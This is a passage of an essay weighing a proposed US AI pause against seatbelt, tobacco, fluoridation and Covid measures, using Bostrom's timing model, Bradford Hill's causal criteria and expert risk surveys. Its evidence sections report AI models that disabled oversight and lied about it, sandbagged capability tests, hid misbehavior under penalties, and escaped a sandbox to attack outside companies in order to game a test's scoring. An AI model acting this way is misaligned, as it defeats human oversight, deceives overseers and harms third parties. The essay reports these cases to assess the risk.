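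or no wait at all if this comes out at zero or less. Waiting is worthwhile only while each extra year removes more risk from AI than it adds from ordinary deaths.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that if the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. At a starting risk of 50 percent it is 9.4 years, and at 5 percent there should be no wait. Faster research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If it halves the risk each year, the best wait at 20 percent rises to 2.6 years because each year of waiting reduces the risk more, while at 50 percent it falls to 3.9 years because the research is finished sooner.

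These short waits depend on a questionable death rate. Bostrom sets the rate before AI at 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5 percent, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, so his model makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they would be. With a rate of 0.76 percent, the best wait in the 20 percent example rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but a model with realistic ages would still give a longer wait than Bostrom's. His later models also use the 2.5 percent rate.

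Bostrom's advice about when to pause is better supported. He expects researchers to learn the most about safety from studying a finished system, so he would build one quickly, then hold it back for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it widely. Sanders and Casar would pause immediately, which on this view uses up the waiting time when it achieves least. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build its successors is closer to Bostrom's approach, though shorter. Bostrom's argument assumes that developers can recognize the critical point and stop there, and that they still control the system when they do.

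In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he describes the race toward superintelligence as a threat to his reaching 65. Bostrom's method is compatible with Haggstrom's view, because the same formula gives a long wait for someone who believes that the risk is very high and that research could lower it steadily.

Another critic, in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, expected people to quote the calculation in favor of speed although it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". The reply was that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and are worth working out separately. That is reasonable, and Bostrom says the calculation doesn't by itself support any policy. But leaving out future people affects how much risk seems acceptable. *A simple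 model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Who loses by a pause

The break-even figure of 0.37 percentage points is an average, and most people's own figure differs from it. A pause is worth having for a given person if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than *f* times her chance of dying during the delay. The table assumes a one-year delay and that AI would prevent half of all deaths at every age.

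| Person | Chance of dying this year | Cut in extinction risk needed to make up for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | About 0.07% | 0.035 percentage points |
| World average | 0.73% | 0.37 percentage points |
| 85-year-old | About 10% | 5 percentage points |
| Patient with an even chance of dying within the year | 50% | 25 percentage points |

If a pause cut the risk by one percentage point, the 20-year-old would gain a great deal. The 85-year-old and the patient would be more likely to die than without the pause, because they could die waiting for safer AI that young people would usually live to see.

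This can reverse the prevention paradox. If the pause cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, it would save about 16 million expected lives but lose 30 million, a net loss for the population. Most people would still benefit, because more than half the world is young enough to have a yearly risk of death below 0.4 percent. The losses would fall mainly on the old and the ill.

A strict ex ante contractualist would side with the patient even if the pause cut the risk by a percentage point, because her chance of surviving the year would fall by 25 points and nobody else has a complaint that strong. But the pause would then save 82 million expected lives and lose 30 million, so the objection from Ted's case applies here too, on a much larger scale. Stefánsson's view also gives the patient extra weight because her chances are already low, but it doesn't require that she always win.

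Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favors speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. For the poor, this assumes that the new treatments would reach them. An older tradition in medical ethics instead puts the young first. It holds that someone who has reached seventy or so has had a full life, so it is worse for a 20-year-old to die than for an 85-year-old. Bostrom replies that years after seventy seem less valuable only because people spend so many of them in poor health, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives. But his argument about health works only if AI can make people young again. If it merely produces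 better drugs, the case for putting the young first is stronger than he allows.

Many old people would accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren. (Bostrom expects this to roughly cancel out, since the young also worry about their parents.) But if a government imposed a pause on a dying patient who wanted AI development to continue, it could not call the pause paternalism, because the pause would not be for her own good. The government would be asking her to give up a chance of survival to make other people safer, and would have to justify the pause to her on those terms.

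## Is the burden of an AI pause low?

Few people would lose as much from an AI pause as the dying patient. Most would not have to do anything, so a pause would take even less effort than a seatbelt law. But a measure can also burden people by costing money, depriving them of benefits, restricting their freedom, lasting a long time, being hard to undo or needing intrusive policing. The table compares the AI pause in Sanders and Casar's bill with the older measures.

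| Part of the burden | Seatbelt laws | Tobacco control | Fluoridation | Covid-19 restrictions | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Seconds per trip | Quitting, or smoking elsewhere | None | Staying home, testing, vaccination | None for most people |
| Money | Almost none | Taxes on smokers, lost sales | Up to about $5 a person each year | Lost wages and trade, large subsidies | Little at first for users, a lot for investors |
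| Benefits forgone | Almost none | The pleasure of smoking | Plain tap water | School, work, company | Whatever newer models would have done |
| Liberty restricted | A minor habit | Smoking and selling | Choice of tap water | Movement and, with mandates, the body | Research, trade and choice of new products |
| Length | Permanent | Permanent | Until officials or voters stop it | Weeks to about two years | Until a new department is ready |
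| Reversibility | Easy | Easy for new bans | Easy, at some expense | Rules end, but lost schooling remains lost | The halt can end, but a lost lead may not return |
| Enforcement | Fines | Shop inspections, fines | None needed | Police, checks at doors | Inspection of developers, up to 20 years in prison |

Seatbelt laws impose a light burden in every row of the table. A pause takes as little effort as fluoridation, but it is closer to the Covid-19 restrictions in the benefits people would forgo and in how hard its effects would be to undo.

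### What people would keep

Tom's Guide expects the bill to slow the release of more powerful tools, but models already released would stay on sale, so people who use chatbots would lose nothing on the first day of a pause. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, by OpenAI's count.

The best argument for calling the burden low is that people rarely miss a product they have never had. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The laboratories did not stop. If they had, and every later model had arrived six months late, people in December 2026 would be using the models of June, and many would barely mind.

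But the existing products would get worse over time, because developers could not update them. A frozen model's knowledge would become more and more outdated, except for what it could look up. If criminals found a way to make it help with cyberattacks, its developer could add filters around it but could not retrain it. The halt to fine-tuning would also seem to stop a hospital from adapting a large model to its own records. These problems would be minor after three months but could be serious after three years.

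### Losses nobody would see

Opponents of an AI pause say its burden looks small because the people who bear it would not know to complain. Unlike a smoker, who knows what a cigarette ban takes from him, a patient would never know that a pause had delayed the drug she needed. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) describes Cleveland Clinic researchers who were using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and predicts that AI will help make energy cheaper.

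Some of that work could continue under the bill, because many scientific models are small. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, with less than a thousandth of the computing that would trigger the pause. Opponents now have better examples of useful work that a pause could delay. Business Standard reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation, and that some were at least ten times better than published designs. A pause would also delay dangerous discoveries. Unreleased Claude models helped to develop an algorithm that bears on new encryption standards. Anthropic and independent cryptographers said it posed no practical threat, but Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in parts of those standards.

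The lost growth could be large even if nobody noticed it. Suppose models newer than today's would add half a percentage point to the annual growth of the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year. A one-year pause would then leave output about $150 billion lower in each later year, or roughly $440 per resident, until AI caught up with where it would have been. If newer models would add only a tenth of a point, the loss would be about $90 per resident. Both growth figures are guesses, but even at the lower one, a pause would cost far more than fluoridation.

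If AI capabilities caught up quickly after the pause, this burden would be smaller. But supporters of a pause can't comfortably hope for that, because a sudden jump in capability is one of the dangers of ending a pause.

### Who would lose money

Developers would not immediately lose their current revenue, because they could keep selling their existing models. They might even save money for a while, because they would not have to pay for pretraining, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the most expensive stage of building a model.

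Investors would lose more, because they have paid for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, in the largest share offering ever, according to UA.News. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that the value of such companies depends on expectations of further breakthroughs. Some of the loss would reach people who take no interest in AI. Within about two weeks of the listing, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which obliges funds that track them to buy the shares. Many people hold such funds in their pensions.

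Shareholders have a weaker complaint than patients. They chose a risky investment, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. Few people thought tobacco shareholders' losses were a good reason not to regulate cigarettes. Still, a very large loss to a few people is part of a pause's burden, even if most voters don't feel sorry for them.

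### The delays companies chose

The only direct evidence about the burden of a pause comes from companies that paused voluntarily. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

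OpenAI has paused training twice in recent months. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, after another model got onto the internet without permission, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI makes it while arguing for rules that would bind its rivals too.

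*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's latest delay, of at least six weeks, "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, Anthropic gave up nearly half of such a lead.

Investors did not seem to mind. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the news broke, though it concedes that the MSCI change may explain some of the rise. It also objects that only Anthropic knows when training was supposed to start. But it accepts that the company did postpone something, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

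A mandatory pause would be a far heavier burden than these delays. Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model. Its smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time, and it released two new models on November 9. A company that pauses voluntarily can also choose when to stop and restart. The bill would stop every developer over the threshold at once, and none of them could decide when to resume.

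The voluntary delays overstate one cost of a pause. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, which is probably most of what OpenAI means by a competitive cost. The rivals gain what it loses, and the customers still get a new model. If every American developer had to stop, none could overtake another, so this cost would largely disappear, but customers would bear more of the burden because no American company could sell them anything newer.

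### How long is temporary?

The pause would last until the new department was ready, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate took two more years to confirm a director. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could easily take as long, and a president who disliked it could delay it further by leaving posts empty.

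Opponents of a pause warn that temporary halts tend to become permanent, but the historical record is mixed. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had a policy for reviewing them. It lifted the halt a little over three years later. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. Almost half a century later the federal government had not approved one, and the ban was still in force.

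California made its halt depend on a technical problem that the state could not solve. The AI bill's pause depends on hiring and rule-making, which the federal government can control, so it seems more likely to last a few years than fifty. But the new department would have a reason to take its time, because the public would blame it for a disaster that followed its approval and hardly ever for a late discovery.

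### Losing ground abroad

If the United States lost its lead in AI during a pause, Congress could not restore it by repealing the pause. Amodei's worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first depends on the size of that lead. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. On that estimate, a one-year American halt could eliminate the lead. AEI notes that the Soviet Union continued its work on biological weapons despite a treaty against them, and expects today's rivals to behave similarly.

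The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. He doubts that China would push the technology much further by itself, and he thinks the United States has other ways to manage the problem, such as export controls on chips. Catching up with a published model is easier than inventing the next one, so a one-year pause might shorten the American lead by less than a year, though nobody knows by how much.

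The burden would be much lower if other countries paused too. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. But under the bill, the American pause would take effect even without the international agreements its sponsors want.

### Is freedom of research like freedom over one's body?

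A vaccine mandate applies to a person's body, while an AI pause applies to laboratories and companies. Mill gives sellers little protection. In *On Liberty*, he calls trade "a social act" that society may regulate, and he objects to laws that keep a product off the market because they restrict the buyer's liberty. By his reasoning, a pause mainly restricts the liberty of customers who want the next model.

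Scientists have a stronger claim to be left unrestricted than shops do, because people need to be free to investigate and publish, including things their governments would rather not hear. But governments have long restricted dangerous experiments while leaving scientists free to think and write about them, and training a very large model is more like running an experiment than holding an opinion. The distinction is less clear when a researcher wants to publish a finished model for anyone to download, since this shares knowledge as well as supplying a product.

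Freedom over one's body should still count for more than freedom to train large models, because an engineer barred from training them can work on small ones, while a person has no alternative to their own body. A patient might reply that her body is at stake too, if the research would have produced her cure. That loss matters, but it belongs among the benefits forgone, and counting it again as a loss of liberty would overstate the burden.

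### What inspectors would have to watch

The bill's penalties would make the AI pause harsher than any seatbelt or tobacco law described so far, though few people would face them. Inspectors could also focus on a few sites at first, because a training run above the threshold needs thousands of advanced chips working together.

Finding secret training runs might require more monitoring. A separate Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require a plan that includes continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Such monitoring could affect organizations that don't build advanced AI, such as banks and hospitals, because they also rent computers from cloud companies. The monitoring would become more intrusive if dangerous models came to need less computing power, since the government would have to lower the threshold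 and watch many more machines. That is a bigger problem for the permanent ban on superintelligence than for a short pause.

### Lighter ways to slow down

A full pause would fail the least infringement condition if one of several milder policies worked as well.

| Option | What developers would have to do | What customers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Nothing at first; later models might be delayed |
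| Audits and outside evaluators | Let outsiders test models and check safety work | Nothing, unless a model fails |
| Capability thresholds | Prove that safeguards work before passing each level | Models whose developers can't prove it |
| Licensing | Get approval before each release | Time, while the regulator decides |
| Full pause | Stop all development above a computing threshold | Every new model above the threshold |

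Amodei's waiting period restricts people least. UA.News reports that an agency could extend it considerably, and safety work would get narrow exceptions. But the waiting period targets one danger, AI that speeds up the building of better AI, and would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a model already on sale.

Audits cover more dangers. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Senate's evaluation bill would apply above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

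Thezvi supports audits but doubts they will have "teeth". The big laboratories already test their models, and he thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He accuses Anthropic of preparing one safety document for California's law and keeping another that it really uses. He also says outside evaluators have not been given all the access Anthropic and OpenAI promised. If he is right, audits would protect people less than a pause.

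OpenAI's thresholds would stop a developer only if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. The first test would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently. According to UA.News, OpenAI has not explained what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The thresholds can't yet replace a pause because they have neither an agreed measure nor a stated penalty.

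Licensing would restrain every developer and still let approved models reach customers, but the paperwork would burden small companies most. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public. Unlike licensing, a pause would help smaller companies compete, because those below the threshold could catch up while the leaders were stopped.

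None of these options is clearly as protective as a full halt, so the least infringement condition doesn't rule out a pause, but it does count against some details of this one. The government could let developers repair faults in released models, with its approval, as long as the repairs didn't make the models more capable. Congress could also set an end date and vote on whether to extend the pause if the department wasn't ready, which would make it harder for a temporary halt to continue through neglect. Supporters might fear that a later Congress would let the pause lapse too early, but they would have to explain why the public should bear the burden of a halt that Congress wasn't willing to renew.

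## Is the evidence for an AI pause clear enough?

The heavier the burden of a measure, the better the evidence for it should be. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence would be enough for him to make a factory replace an oil that probably caused cancer. But he wanted "very strong evidence" before making people burn a fuel they disliked or give up cigarettes. An AI pause would take almost no effort from most people, but they could lose a great deal from it, so slight evidence would not be enough.

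Supporters of a pause have to show both that the danger is real and that a pause would reduce it. Someone can believe AI may destroy civilization and still think a halt in one country would increase the danger.

### Applying Bradford Hill's considerations

Hill listed nine things to consider when deciding whether one thing causes another, all of which start from an observed pattern. In the opening weeks of London's 1854 cholera epidemic, for example, 71 people died per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water, compared with 5 per 10,000 houses that got cleaner water from a rival company. Nobody can make such a comparison for an AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one. We therefore don't know how strong the association is or whether the supposed cause came before its effect, both of which Hill considered.

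His considerations are more useful for judging the smaller claim that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) sometimes get around the limits people set for them. A good deal of evidence, some of it experimental, supports this claim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote with advisers from over 30 countries, describes models that disabled simulated oversight when researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that high scores would restrict their release.

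Hill most valued experiments that removed the suspected cause. At a nickel refinery in South Wales, 11 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners died of nasal cancer in ten years, when less than one death would have been expected. The refinery had changed its process in 1923, and none of the men who started work after that developed the disease. Hill considered the case proved, although nobody had identified the chemical responsible. AI researchers have had less success. They have reduced evasive behavior by changing how they train and test models, but they haven't eliminated it, and penalizing it can produce a model that merely hides it better.

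Two incidents in 2026 affected real organizations, and a skeptic would find it harder to say that researchers provoked them with artificial instructions. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports the findings of two outside groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and outwit it. In September, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, according to a speech by Sanders that the Hindustan Times reported. Sanders called it the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching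 a sovereign government.

The laboratory results and the incidents support the same conclusion, and Hill gave a lot of weight to similar results from different methods. But the July agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise, and neither account includes any deaths.

Hill also looked for a dose-response relationship, such as the steady rise in lung cancer with each extra daily cigarette. AI shows early signs of one, since more capable systems seem likelier to exploit mistakes in the feedback they get during training. Capability, the dose in this case, is rising quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also found that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, one of the groups that investigated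 the July attack, later estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

None of these measurements shows how more capable systems would behave. Toxicologists usually estimate the effect of a small dose from larger ones that have already hurt people, as they did with fluoride. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to do the reverse and extrapolate from current systems to capabilities that no system has yet had. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that there is not enough evidence to tell whether the behavior of today's systems would develop into a loss of control.

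Analogy is the weakest of the considerations here. Hill thought that after thalidomide, doctors should accept weaker evidence that another drug was harmful in pregnancy. No earlier technology has harmed humanity the way thalidomide harmed babies, so people use looser comparisons. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* describes a sixteenth-century vicar who wanted to get rid of printing before it destroyed the church, and an Ohio school board that called the railroad a device of Satan. These stories show that people often fear new technology without good reason. But a printing press could not break into a hospital's computers, as AI might, and the essay's claim that human-like AI was not progressing as fast as people feared is now out of date.

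The gaps show that the case for expecting a catastrophe depends on a large inference from observed misbehavior to a disaster no one has seen. They don't show that AI is safe, because Hill did not consider any item on his list essential.

### Epidemiology without deaths

Some writers hope to get around these gaps by borrowing more directly from public health. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) points out that officials acted on cholera and smoking long before anyone understood the mechanism. He thinks institutions could also act on AI without understanding its inner workings, by recording its outputs in a standard form and looking for patterns.

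In Tempest-Walters's scheme, a second AI model grades each piece of advice that a professional receives from the first. One score measures whether the advice fits the relevant policy, and another measures whether evidence supports it. A hospital might learn that one kind of cancer recommendation contradicts its guidelines three-quarters of the time, and could start checking those recommendations without knowing why the first model gets them wrong. Tempest-Walters tried the scoring on treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. Repeated scores agreed fairly well, but he has not yet tested whether low scores predict harm.

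The scheme requires an established body of evidence, a written policy and accountable experts who can overrule the AI. A hospital has all of these, but nobody has them for extinction, which would not leave a series of cases to study. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) instead treats AI as an exposure like air pollution, but it also concerns present-day health, such as whether heavy chatbot use makes teenagers depressed. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues note that moderate use might help people and extreme use might harm them.

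Public health provides a sound precedent for acting before a mechanism is known, but that precedent doesn't fit catastrophic AI risk. The cholera and smoking researchers had data on thousands of deaths but didn't know the mechanism, while people who warn of an AI catastrophe have proposed several mechanisms but have no deaths to study.

### What experts estimate

The debate over an AI pause relies on experts' guesses rather than data on deaths. AI Impacts, a research group, emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about a tenth replied. It collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Two newer surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, used different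 definitions of catastrophe.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 10%, mean about 18% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
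| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The definitions matter. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so a figure from the second survey is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Answers to the AI Impacts survey also varied widely, with about half the researchers giving a figure below 10 percent and a quarter giving at least 25 percent. That survey's median had been 5 percent a year earlier, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) collected forecasts from 2,778 people.

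Agreement between surveys does not necessarily confirm a finding, because they may all share the same error. Hill illustrated this with researchers who ask ulcer patients about recent crises at home and compare their answers with those of hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him still has to go to the hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. Ulcers would therefore seem to follow domestic crises however many times researchers repeated the study.

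A survey that nine out of ten people ignore may have a similar fault if worried researchers are more likely to answer. AI Impacts defends the method in its *FAQ* by noting that it randomly assigned differently worded questions in 2023, and every version had a median of 5 or 10 percent. That is a good check on the wording but not on who replied. Selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question.

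In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the answers varied far less than people's do. This adds almost no evidence, because the models learned from what people had written.

Company insiders often give higher figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who says about 50 percent without giving a date. Irving was one of 12 people in a series of interviews whose makers admit that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Unlike the surveyed researchers, insiders can see unreleased models.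 *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, but outsiders cannot check whether those employees are right.

### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024) that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from physics and observation, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and nobody can tell which forecasters are good at judging this kind of event.

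It would be hard to learn from experience which forecast of AI disaster is right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of possible disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each of them 10 percent. Each disaster that fails to happen shifts the odds toward the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It would take 32 of these to favor her by 20 to 1, and humanity will not get 32 separate trials of superintelligence.

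The surveys support the two men's doubts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while people with excellent records on shorter-term questions gave 0.38 percent, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. AI Impacts' respondents expected a 50 percent chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they didn't expect the same chance of machines that could automate every occupation until 2098. The two achievements are nearly the same, yet changing the description moved the answer by 56 years.

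Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is close to the condition of public justification, which an unexplained estimate of 10 percent would not satisfy.

Defenders of the estimates concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, says "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of extinction but considers 10 percent within a decade reasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody can know the objective probability but holds that expert opinion should still influence policy. Their best reply is that a government can't avoid guessing, because if it declines to pause, it is acting as if a pause would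 reduce the risk too little to justify the delay.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the skeptics Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures such as stronger cyber defenses, which are worth having whether the risk of extinction is high or negligible. That is a strong argument for taking those measures first, but a less persuasive one for doing nothing more, because better defenses may not stop a system far more capable than the people defending themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put the 10 percent estimate into a formula as if someone had measured it, but its unreliability is no reason to assume the risk is zero.

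Other skeptics doubt the danger itself. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that evolution gave people a drive to dominate, and that a machine can be intelligent without it. The Hugging Face attack weakens this reassurance, because the agents apparently broke in to get information about a test, which required no wish to dominate anyone. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report* think monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. They may be right, but models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which makes monitoring less reliable.

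People can also take the danger seriously without being pessimistic overall. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. Nearly two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

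### Would a pause reduce the danger?

A pause helps only if people use the extra time well. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many unsolved problems they could work on, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to verify that a system does what its designers specified. But the list isn't evidence that an extra year would solve them. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk, although Bostrom's calculation depends on that rate.

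Sanders and Casar's bill could even slow safety research, because its halt to fine-tuning would apply to researchers too. They often fine-tune models, for example to test whether further training makes a deceptive model honest. Without an exemption, they would have to study older or smaller models, whose faults may differ from those of the most dangerous models.

The pauses that companies have tried are not very encouraging. OpenAI's pause after the July attack did not prevent another breakout in September. That pause was short, so a longer one might still work, but pausing clearly doesn't produce good safeguards by itself.

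Companies could undo part of a pause's benefit by stockpiling hardware. The cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If companies kept buying chips during a one-year halt, the first model they trained afterward could be 3.5 times as expensive as the last one before it. The pause would still delay dangerous systems, but researchers would miss the intermediate models, whose failures might have shown them what to fix. Sanders also wants a moratorium on new data centers, which would limit the stockpile but impose a heavier burden.

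Rival countries could also undo the gain. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 percentage points, American developers account for 8 of them, and a year of research would remove a tenth of the American share. A one-year American pause would then cut the risk by 0.8 points, more than the break-even figure of 0.37 in the earlier example. The gain would disappear if foreign developers responded by rushing and their share rose from 2 points to 2.8. No one knows whether they would. Hassabis has endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, but that falls well short of agreeing to stop.

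Some evidence, though only expert opinion, also suggests that milder measures would achieve a lot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 18 risks above 10 percent, but only five when they assumed that governments and companies would adopt practical safeguards. Those five include weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities in AI systems, which are among the main reasons people give for a pause. The study therefore supports starting with ordinary safeguards, but it doesn't show that they would be enough.

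### How would anyone know it had worked?

Researchers could see that seatbelt laws worked because deaths fell in states that had them. A successful AI pause would leave no such record. Suppose a pause that works cuts the probability of human extinction from 10 percent to 9. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the pause had worked, and then saw humanity survive, should become only 50.3 percent confident, because survival was almost as likely if the pause had failed.

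A pause could still succeed by a more modest standard, if the research that follows it shows how large the danger is. This happened in biology, though nobody can say whether that pause prevented a disaster. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating new diseases. Scientists met the next year at Asilomar, California, to plan precautions, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger directly, for instance by exposing mice to bacteria that carried a virus's DNA. The danger proved much smaller than they had feared, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years.

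Congress could similarly name in advance the measurements that an AI pause ought to improve, such as how often agents break their limits in a standard test, and check them before allowing development to resume. But unlike bacteria, a model might recognize the test and break fewer limits during it, then just as many as before once it ends. Researchers would first need tests that models can't detect.

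### The precautionary principle

Sanders told the Senate on December 2 that he "would rather be safe than sorry", a popular form of the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a more careful version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that version, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions call for protection wherever serious harm is possible, and require anyone who wants to go ahead with an activity to prove that it is safe.

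The toxicologist Steven Gilbert thinks the end of Hill's lecture resembles the principle. Hill says there that incomplete science does not free anyone to ignore existing knowledge or postpone the action that knowledge seems to require. His last lines are less cautious. He concedes that the world may end tonight, but says that on the available evidence most people get ready to catch the 8:30 the next morning.

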